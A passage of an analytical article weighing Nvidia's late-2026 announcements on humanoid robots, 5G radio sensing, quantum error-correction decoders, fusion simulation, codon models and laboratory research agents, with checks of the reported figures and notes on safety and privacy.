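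The certificate doesn't cover GR00T 2's decisions either. Even when the chip works perfectly, the model can make the robot reach for a person's hand instead of a part. Robot makers usually guard against such errors with a separate, simpler safety function that can override the model.

Even that isn't simple on a humanoid, because a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power. 机器最前线, citing the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that NEURA's 4NE-1 humanoid collapsed at this year's Computex trade show in Taipei after a brief communication fault triggered a safety shutdown. The shutdown worked as designed, but the fall could have hurt anyone standing next to the robot.

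### Three deployments and the role of Alpamayo 2 Edge

In its December announcement, Nvidia grouped robots that already earn money with projects still in development. The three below show the difference.

| Machine | Working use | Trial, development or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics | Moves goods for the logistics company GXO and works for the parts maker Schaeffler | System for detecting people on the new Digit 5 |
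| CLOiD, a humanoid from LG | Carries and assembles parts at LG's washing machine factory in Tennessee, according to 中金在线 | May still be a pilot |
| Caterpillar's construction machines | None reported with this Nvidia system | Operator assistance and autonomous work |

Digit has the clearest record. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) names GXO and Schaeffler as customers, and Agility trained the robot in Isaac's simulations. For Digit 5, Agility is adding IGX Thor and Nvidia's Halos safety system so the robot can detect people nearby. Existing customers' experience doesn't show how well these additions work.

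LG's robot is harder to judge. It uses Nvidia's GR00T technology, and 中金在线 describes it as deployed, but that could mean one robot under constant supervision or fifty working alone. Judging the deployment would require knowing how many robots there are, how long they work without help and what share of parts they handle. LG also owns the factory, so it may keep a robot there that an outside customer would reject.

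Caterpillar has sold self-driving mining trucks for years, but its work with Nvidia is at an earlier stage. It's using Jetson Thor as the on-board computer and developing autonomous functions with Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model. Alpamayo 2 Edge helps machines navigate, whereas GR00T 2 is mainly for handling objects. Nvidia adapted Alpamayo 2 Edge from its models for cars and intends it for farm, mining, construction and warehouse vehicles, as well as walking robots.

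At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up only 4 GB, so it fits on a computer inside the vehicle and keeps working in a quarry with no network. Waiting for an answer from a data center could be dangerous, because a loader moving at 5 metres a second travels half a metre in a tenth of a second. But a car model learns from roads with lanes and signs, which building sites don't have. Caterpillar will have to show that the model recognises a trench or a worker crouching behind a pile of gravel.

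Foxconn and Siemens are at a similar stage with GR00T 2. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating it.

Customers have become more demanding too. In a November Morgan Stanley survey reported by 机器最前线, 82% of companies wanted a robot to pay for itself within three years, and only 18% of those already using robots were satisfied with them. The robot itself makes up only 40% to 60% of the lifetime cost, so a $100,000 machine may cost its owner around $200,000 over its lifetime. Cheaper training with GR00T 2 would reduce part of that, but not the cost of stopping a production line.

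### How Aerial Sense detects objects

Nvidia also wants mobile networks to help machines locate people and vehicles. Aerial Sense, its open-source collection of software, data and sample programs, uses ordinary 5G signals, and later 6G ones, roughly as radar does.

A 5G antenna constantly sends out radio waves, and some of them bounce off cars, people and walls. The network has a record of the signal it transmitted, so it can search the incoming signal for delayed copies. An echo that returns after one microsecond has travelled 300 metres, which puts the object 150 metres away. Small differences in when the echo reaches each of several antennas show the direction it came from.

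Movement changes an echo's frequency. At 3.5 GHz, a person walking towards the antenna at 1.5 metres a second raises it by 35 hertz. This tiny shift helps the software separate the person's echo from the much stronger echoes of buildings, whose frequency doesn't change. Engineers call this moving target indication (MTI), and one of Nvidia's AI methods is called Neural MTI.

A 5G signal 100 MHz wide can separate objects only if their distances from the antenna differ by at least about 1.5 metres, so two people walking close behind each other may look like one. The antenna's own transmission can also drown out faint echoes.

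Nvidia says its AI methods make detection up to 1.4 times as accurate. According to 杨, the comparison is with "non-accelerated" methods of combining communication and sensing, which also use radio signals. It doesn't include a dedicated radar or a camera, either of which might still do better. If accuracy means the share of objects detected, the non-accelerated method must have found 71% or fewer, since 1.4 times anything higher would exceed 100%. A buyer would also need the number of false alarms, because a system can find more cars by reporting more echoes as cars.

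### The trials at government sites and stadiums

The consulting company Booz Allen is piloting shared AI-RAN infrastructure at ten government sites, using the same computers to run the mobile network and AI programs. Sensing could be one of those programs, but the pilot doesn't amount to ten successful tests of it.

T-Mobile, Nokia, the venue operator AEG and the software company Vaidio are trying out parking management and safety analysis at stadiums. Vaidio specialises in analysing video, so some of the results may come from cameras that send their pictures over 5G rather than from radio echoes. A fair test would compare the radio system and the cameras separately against a hand count of the cars, including at night and in heavy rain.

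Highway 9 Networks is testing private 5G in car factories, where it helps mobile robots understand their surroundings and plan routes. A robot's cameras can't see a forklift coming around a corner, but a ceiling antenna might detect it. The robot should still be able to stop by itself if the network fails.

### Privacy

Radio sensing has a privacy advantage over cameras, because an echo doesn't show a face or a number plate. But it also works in the dark, and it can detect people who aren't carrying a phone. It is harder to avoid than phone tracking, because people's bodies reflect radio waves even if they leave their phones at home.

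The greater risk comes from combining records. A mobile operator already has a rough location for each customer's phone. If it also records the path of every moving object, it could match the two sets of records and put names to many of the paths. That might show who met whom at a stadium, or who visited a government office and how long they stayed.

Operators can prevent much of this by keeping only the data the job requires. A parking system needs the number of free spaces, so it can count the cars, save the total and delete the echoes within seconds. Keeping phone records out of the sensing software would make matching harder. Before joining a trial, a venue should get in writing how long data will be stored and who can access it, and tell visitors that the system is running. Nvidia's open-source release helps outsiders inspect the code, but they still can't see how a particular stadium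 has set it up.

### Colosseum 2.0

Researchers may get a better place to test such systems at Northeastern University in Boston. The university already runs Colosseum, a large machine that imitates radio conditions for indoor tests of wireless systems. Northeastern and Nvidia are investing in a successor, Colosseum 2.0, to develop 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. According to 杨, the plan combines a cluster of GB300 NVL72 racks with Nvidia's open-source Aerial software and Nvidia's computers for running radio networks.

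According to NVIDIA (2026), researchers would test an idea first in simulation and then on live wireless networks. For sensing, the live test matters more. A program that finds every car in a simulated car park may make errors in a real one when the asphalt is wet or a bus passes, and a live test would reveal this before anyone relied on the program at a stadium.

Northeastern expects the testbed, which doesn't exist yet, to serve up to 3,000 researchers in its first three years. That total could count someone who logs in once as much as a team that works there every day. Because the planned equipment comes from Nvidia, researchers would need access to other companies' hardware to test whether a result depends on Nvidia's chips.

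## Judging the fusion, medical and quantum results

The quantum computing and fusion energy figures in Nvidia's December research announcements come from the company's own tests, and most of the medical work is still in development.

### Physical and logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. This should let quantum computers solve some problems that ordinary machines can't, such as simulating complicated molecules. But qubits fail too often. *TCBP-JOBS*, an Nvidia paper (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), puts the failure rate at around one in 1,000 operations. Useful programs need a rate of one in 10 billion or lower.

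Engineers try to close this gap by spreading the information of one logical qubit, the kind a program uses, over many physical qubits, the actual devices. To look for errors, the computer checks whether groups of physical qubits are consistent with each other, because reading a qubit directly would destroy the combination it holds.

For example, suppose three ordinary bits should all be equal. The computer compares the first bit with the second and the second with the third. If only the first pair differs, either the first bit has flipped or the other two both have. If each bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping, the first explanation is 999 times as likely, so the computer corrects the first bit.

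A decoder is the program that works out which errors most likely occurred. In a real quantum computer, it has to interpret hundreds of checks at once, and a huge number of error combinations could have produced the same results. If it picks the wrong kind of combination, its correction leaves the logical qubit with an error.

The decoder also has to keep up with the qubits. A computer with superconducting qubits produces a new round of check results about every microsecond, according to Howe and colleagues, and one with trapped ions or neutral atoms does so every few milliseconds at most. Suppose a decoder needs 1.1 microseconds for each microsecond of results. Some steps of a program can't start until the decoder has caught up, and the qubits keep producing results during the wait. Each wait is therefore 10% longer than the one before, and after 100 such steps the wait is almost 14,000 times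 as long as the first.

### The decoder on Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia found that Groq 3 LPX, the low-latency system it also promotes for checking agents' actions, works well for quantum computing. The company reports up to five times the accuracy, nearly 14 times the speed and more than 20% fewer physical qubits needed, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026).

Groq 3 LPX suits decoding because its timing is predictable. A decoder has to respond in around 10 microseconds (NVIDIA, 2026). The compiler fixes the timing of every step before the program starts, and each chip keeps its data in 500 MB of fast on-chip memory. This avoids occasional slow responses, which would delay every later step that depends on them.

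Nvidia tested two families of error-correcting codes. The surface code needs connections only between neighbouring qubits. Bivariate-bicycle codes, such as the "gross code", fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between distant qubits. The comparisons below come from an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's blog post, and the company warns that the summary may be incomplete.

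| Compared with | Code | Reported advantage of Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| PyMatching, a decoder on a CPU | Surface code | More than 10 times as fast |
| Relay-BP, a decoder on a GPU | Gross code | Less than a hundredth of the delay |
| Decoders on FPGAs, chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure | Apparently the gross code | 14 times as fast per iteration |

The headline 14-times speedup is probably per iteration, which is one pass in which the decoder updates its estimates of where the errors are. If the decoder on Groq 3 LPX needs more passes than the one on the FPGA, the overall speedup is less than 14 times.

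The 14-fold speedup also depends on which FPGA design Nvidia used for comparison. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) lists an FPGA version of Relay-BP that takes 24 nanoseconds per iteration on the gross code. A decoder 14 times as fast would take 1.7 nanoseconds, which is less than three cycles of the Groq chip's 1.5 GHz clock and seems too short for a complete iteration. Nvidia may have compared its chips with a slower design, or with one that handled a harder version of the problem.

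That FPGA is already fast enough for a superconducting computer. On average it decodes 12 rounds in an estimated 480 nanoseconds, while the qubits take about 12 microseconds to produce those rounds. Extra speed therefore helps mainly by leaving time for a more accurate decoder. Groq 3 LPX is also easier to reprogram. 凤凰网 reports that researchers can try new decoding methods on it without customising the hardware.

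"Five times the accuracy" most likely means a fifth as many logical errors. That figure is a best case, since the blog's summary describes the error rates as "comparable to or better than" those of the leading alternatives. Nvidia names the codes and the competing decoders but no quantum computer, so it probably used simulated errors. Nvidia ran the test itself and has so far published the results in a press release and a blog post.

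Quantinuum has tested real-time decoding on an actual quantum computer, using a different Nvidia processor. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that an Nvidia GPU decoded errors while the company's Helios machine ran a fault-tolerant computation. Helios uses trapped ions, so the GPU had much more time to decode errors than it would have with superconducting qubits.

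Such slow machines may not need a GPU. In *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026) ran the decoding for up to 408 logical qubits on one ordinary processor. They work for IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, and assumed that each round takes 1 to 5 milliseconds. Waiting for the decoder lengthened the computation by less than 0.3% at a physical error rate of 0.01%, and by less than 12% at 0.05%. Groq 3 LPX therefore makes most sense for superconducting qubits and other fast types.

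### What a 20% saving means

The surface code comes in different sizes, described by a number called the distance. A larger distance protects against more errors but needs more qubits. For distance d, one logical qubit takes

2d² − 1 physical qubits

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 1,000 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 449 | 449,000 |
| 17 | 577 | 577,000 |
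| 19 | 721 | 721,000 |

If a better decoder makes distance 15 as reliable as distance 17 was before, a computer with 1,000 logical qubits needs 128,000 fewer physical qubits, a saving of 22%. This would fit Nvidia's accuracy figure if each step up in the table cuts logical errors to a fifth, because a decoder that makes a fifth as many errors would then save one step. Nvidia may have calculated its 20% differently.

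The saving in physical qubits depends heavily on the decoder used for comparison. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) reports that a decoder called Rapids needs 721 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 1,921 for a simple method called union-find. That is 62% fewer, but Nvidia may have compared its decoder with a stronger baseline, so the figures don't show that Rapids is three times as good.

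A better code can save far more physical qubits than a better decoder. The gross code holds 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, including those that perform the checks, or 24 per logical qubit. Howe and colleagues note that with a very accurate decoder, the gross code is as reliable as surface codes that need 14 to 19 times as many physical qubits. With faster but less accurate decoders, that advantage falls to about 10 times.

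According to *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company Iceberg Quantum estimates that 1,000 logical qubits would take 150,000 physical ones. A further 20% saving would remove 30,000 of these, unless Iceberg already assumed an equally good decoder. 凤凰网 connects Nvidia's result with a US programme to build a scientifically useful quantum computer by 2028. A decoder can reduce the number of physical qubits needed, but someone still has to build and control the other 120,000.

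### The 13,000-fold figure from November

Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, Nvidia had announced another decoder, TCBP-JOBS, with an even larger speedup. It runs on GPUs and decodes up to 13,000 times as fast for research. Nvidia also announced plans to connect its DGX B200 systems to IBM's quantum computers and to set up a design platform with IBM and Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. Both the decoder and the partnership are separate from the Groq result.

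TCBP-JOBS is mainly for people who design codes, who simulate millions of error patterns and count how often the decoder gets them wrong. Howe and colleagues decoded 24.2 million patterns in 45 minutes on one GPU. The same benchmark takes Tesseract, a very accurate decoder from Google, about 12 weeks on a 64-core server. The factor of 13,000 compares TCBP-JOBS with one of Tesseract's slower settings, on bivariate-bicycle codes.

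The decoder is still far too slow for a superconducting computer. It takes 4.08 milliseconds to decode 12 rounds of the gross code, about 340 times as long as the qubits take to produce them. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines could use it while they run.

The GPU decoder and Nvidia's surface-code decoder for Groq 3 LPX both use a small neural network called TCBP. A standard method, belief propagation, repeatedly updates the estimated probability of every possible error, and TCBP adjusts the final probabilities based on how each estimate changed along the way. The GPU decoder then runs a broad search for the best correction, while the LPX decoder uses union-find, so accuracy results for one don't apply to the other.

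The evidence for the November work is stronger because Nvidia published a paper with detailed comparisons, including unfavourable ones. TCBP-JOBS matched Tesseract's accuracy at physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.4%, but Tesseract was more accurate at 0.05% and below. Quantum computer builders hope to reach those lower rates, so this weakness could matter more as qubits improve.

### A faster fusion simulation

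Fusion releases energy by joining hydrogen nuclei into helium, as the sun does. It requires an extremely hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. Experiments are expensive, so researchers first simulate how the plasma will behave.

Nvidia's new cuPlasma library runs such simulations on GPUs. Its development partners are the companies Pacific Fusion and Inertia Enterprises and three national laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Savannah River and Princeton Plasma Physics), according to 钛媒体's *英伟达推出cuPlasma计算库，加速核聚变研究及新能源开发*.

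A plasma simulation divides space into small cells. For each cell, the computer calculates how properties such as density, temperature and magnetic field change over a tiny time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step. Each cell depends mostly on its neighbours, so the work divides well among GPUs, which only have to exchange results for the cells along the borders between their regions.

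In Nvidia's largest reported test, 60 Rubin GPUs finished a three-dimensional simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells in just over four days, compared with four months on 60 CPU-based systems, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026). Nvidia reports a 30-fold speedup. The test compared equal numbers of GPUs and CPU systems but didn't match their price or electricity use, so a laboratory can't calculate its savings from that figure.

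Researchers could also use the extra speed for more detail. Halving the width of the cells in all three directions produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the simulation takes 16 times as much work. A 30-fold speedup therefore allows cells a little less than half as wide in the same computing time. That may be enough to show small swirls that the coarser simulation missed, but the gain in detail is much smaller than 30-fold.

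### Approximate models and the digital twin

cuPlasma still calculates every step. A much faster alternative is a surrogate model, usually a neural network that learns from finished simulations. Researchers give it the starting conditions and outcomes of many runs, and it learns to predict the outcome directly. It can then answer in seconds or less, but only approximately, and it may be badly wrong about conditions unlike those in its training data.

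The 30-fold speedup doesn't come from such a shortcut, so the loss of accuracy should be small, but EconoTimes reports no error figure. Researchers would want to know how closely the results match those of the CPU program and, more importantly, measurements from real plasma.

Faster simulations can supply the training data for a surrogate. In a year, the 60 GPUs could finish about 90 simulations of the size Nvidia tested, compared with three on the CPU systems. Ninety examples is still a small training set for a neural network, so developers would probably add many smaller simulations. Nvidia says two-dimensional simulations run up to 60 times as fast on a single GPU.

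A surrogate may be necessary for another project, a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of SPARC, the demonstration fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing. Operators can't wait four days if they want to compare a result with the twin before the next experiment. Using the twin to control the plasma live would be even harder, since it might have to respond within milliseconds.

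Nvidia is joining this project alongside four national laboratories and industrial partners. The project is still a plan and has no speed or error results yet. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant. Those papers support the plant's design rather than the digital twin.

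### What the partners can test

The other partners have narrower tasks:

- Pacific Fusion wants to simulate the fuel targets for a system driven by electrical pulses.
- Lawrence Livermore is working on how laser beams travel in its National Ignition Facility, which could help it choose better pulse shapes.
- Princeton is studying instabilities that disrupt fusion.
- Savannah River is modelling the fuel cycle.

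Lawrence Livermore can probably check its results soonest, because the National Ignition Facility already exists. Its researchers could predict the outcome of a laser shot, fire the laser and compare. Pacific Fusion will have to wait longer to test its results on its own planned system. It broke ground on its research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque only in August, according to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026).

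cuPlasma can help fusion teams reach a better design sooner. A team that tries ten target designs one after another, each with a simulation like Nvidia's, would need about six weeks instead of more than three years. It could discard the bad designs before paying to build them. But it would still have to build the machine, make parts that survive inside it and generate more electricity than the whole plant uses. Simulation can help with some of that work, but it can't make construction 30 times faster.

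### How CodonFM reads silent mutations

Cells build proteins by reading RNA three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, adds one amino acid to the protein or tells the cell to stop. RNA's four letters form 64 codons for 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. CUG and CUA, for example, both add leucine. A mutation that changes CUG to CUA is called silent because the protein's sequence stays the same.

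A silent mutation can still cause disease. Cells read some codons more slowly than others, which can change how a protein folds or how much of it they make. The mutation may also make the RNA break down sooner, or disrupt how the cell cuts and joins it before reading it. A model that takes only the amino acid sequence as input can't detect these effects, because the mutation doesn't change that sequence.

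CodonFM 5B looks at the codons. Models of this kind usually learn by guessing hidden codons in natural sequences from the codons around them. If evolution has tended to keep a certain codon in a certain context, the model learns to expect it there. A researcher can then score a mutation by comparing two of the model's probabilities:

score = ln(probability of the new codon / probability of the original codon)

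Suppose the model gives CUG a probability of 40% at one position and CUA 2%. A change from CUG to CUA then scores ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3, which marks it as unusual. An unusual change isn't necessarily harmful, so a laboratory would still have to test the mutation in cells.

The same ability could help vaccine designers, who can choose among different RNA sequences for one protein. If each of 100 amino acids has three possible codons, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. No laboratory could test them all, but a model could identify a few dozen that resemble sequences cells already handle well.

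The new model has 5 billion parameters, five times as many as its predecessor. 杨 reports that researchers have used it in work on vaccines, antibodies and CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and that the company Therna Biosciences is exploring applications. He gives no benchmark scores comparing it with its predecessor or other models, and its larger size doesn't show that its predictions are better.

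Anyone can run the comparison, because the model is open. A good test would use silent mutations whose effects laboratories have already measured, and compare both versions of CodonFM with a very simple baseline, such as how common each codon is in human genes. The test genes should have no close relatives in the training data, since a model could otherwise score well because it was trained on a nearly identical gene. At two bytes per parameter, CodonFM 5B takes up 10 GB, so a hospital could run it on one good graphics card without sending patients' genetic data elsewhere.

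### Verily's research assistant

The health company Verily is developing an AI Research Assistant that analyses disease risks, looks for gene changes worth studying and collects the scientific evidence about them. NVIDIA describes Verily's data platform, Verily Pre, as a "trusted agentic environment" for building research agents.

Suppose a researcher asks which gene changes raise the risk of kidney disease. The assistant might plan a comparison between patients with and without the disease, run the analysis and look up the strongest candidates in the literature. The researcher may then notice that the patients with the disease were much older. The assistant would revise the plan to match the two groups by age and repeat the analysis. Because the experiment uses existing data, a complete cycle could take minutes.

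Such speed makes false discoveries easier. If the assistant tests 20,000 genes and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it will find about 1,000 "risk genes" even if none of them affects the disease. Researchers normally use a much stricter threshold and confirm the genes that pass in a second group of patients. With an agent, they should also keep a record of every analysis it tried, because a result that appears in only one of 50 analyses is far less convincing than the same result from the only analysis run.

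### Medra's laboratory agent

Medra's agent, AI Experimentalist, works with physical experiments and uses each round's results to adjust the conditions for the next. The laboratory equipment makers Danaher and Tecan are also connecting agents to instruments, so that an agent can operate microscopes and automated equipment according to a research plan. 杨 describes these projects and Verily's assistant without giving any results, so they count as work in development.

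In a hypothetical cycle, a laboratory wants its cells to produce more of an antibody. The agent plans a first round at 31, 34 and 37 °C, and the automated equipment grows the cells and measures 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1 grams per litre. The agent could then try 33 and 35 °C and repeat 34 °C. If the second run at 34 °C gives only 1.1 grams per litre, the first result may have been luck, and the agent should repeat more of the measurements before it narrows the range.

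Laboratories already have statistical programs that use earlier results to choose the conditions for the next experiment. A fair trial would give the agent, one of these programs and an experienced scientist the same equipment and number of experiments, then compare the best yield each one reached. It should also count failed runs, since an agent that misreads an instrument can waste a week of cell growth.

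If the cells need five days to grow in each round, a faster AI model saves almost no time, but an agent that finds good conditions in six rounds instead of eight saves ten days.
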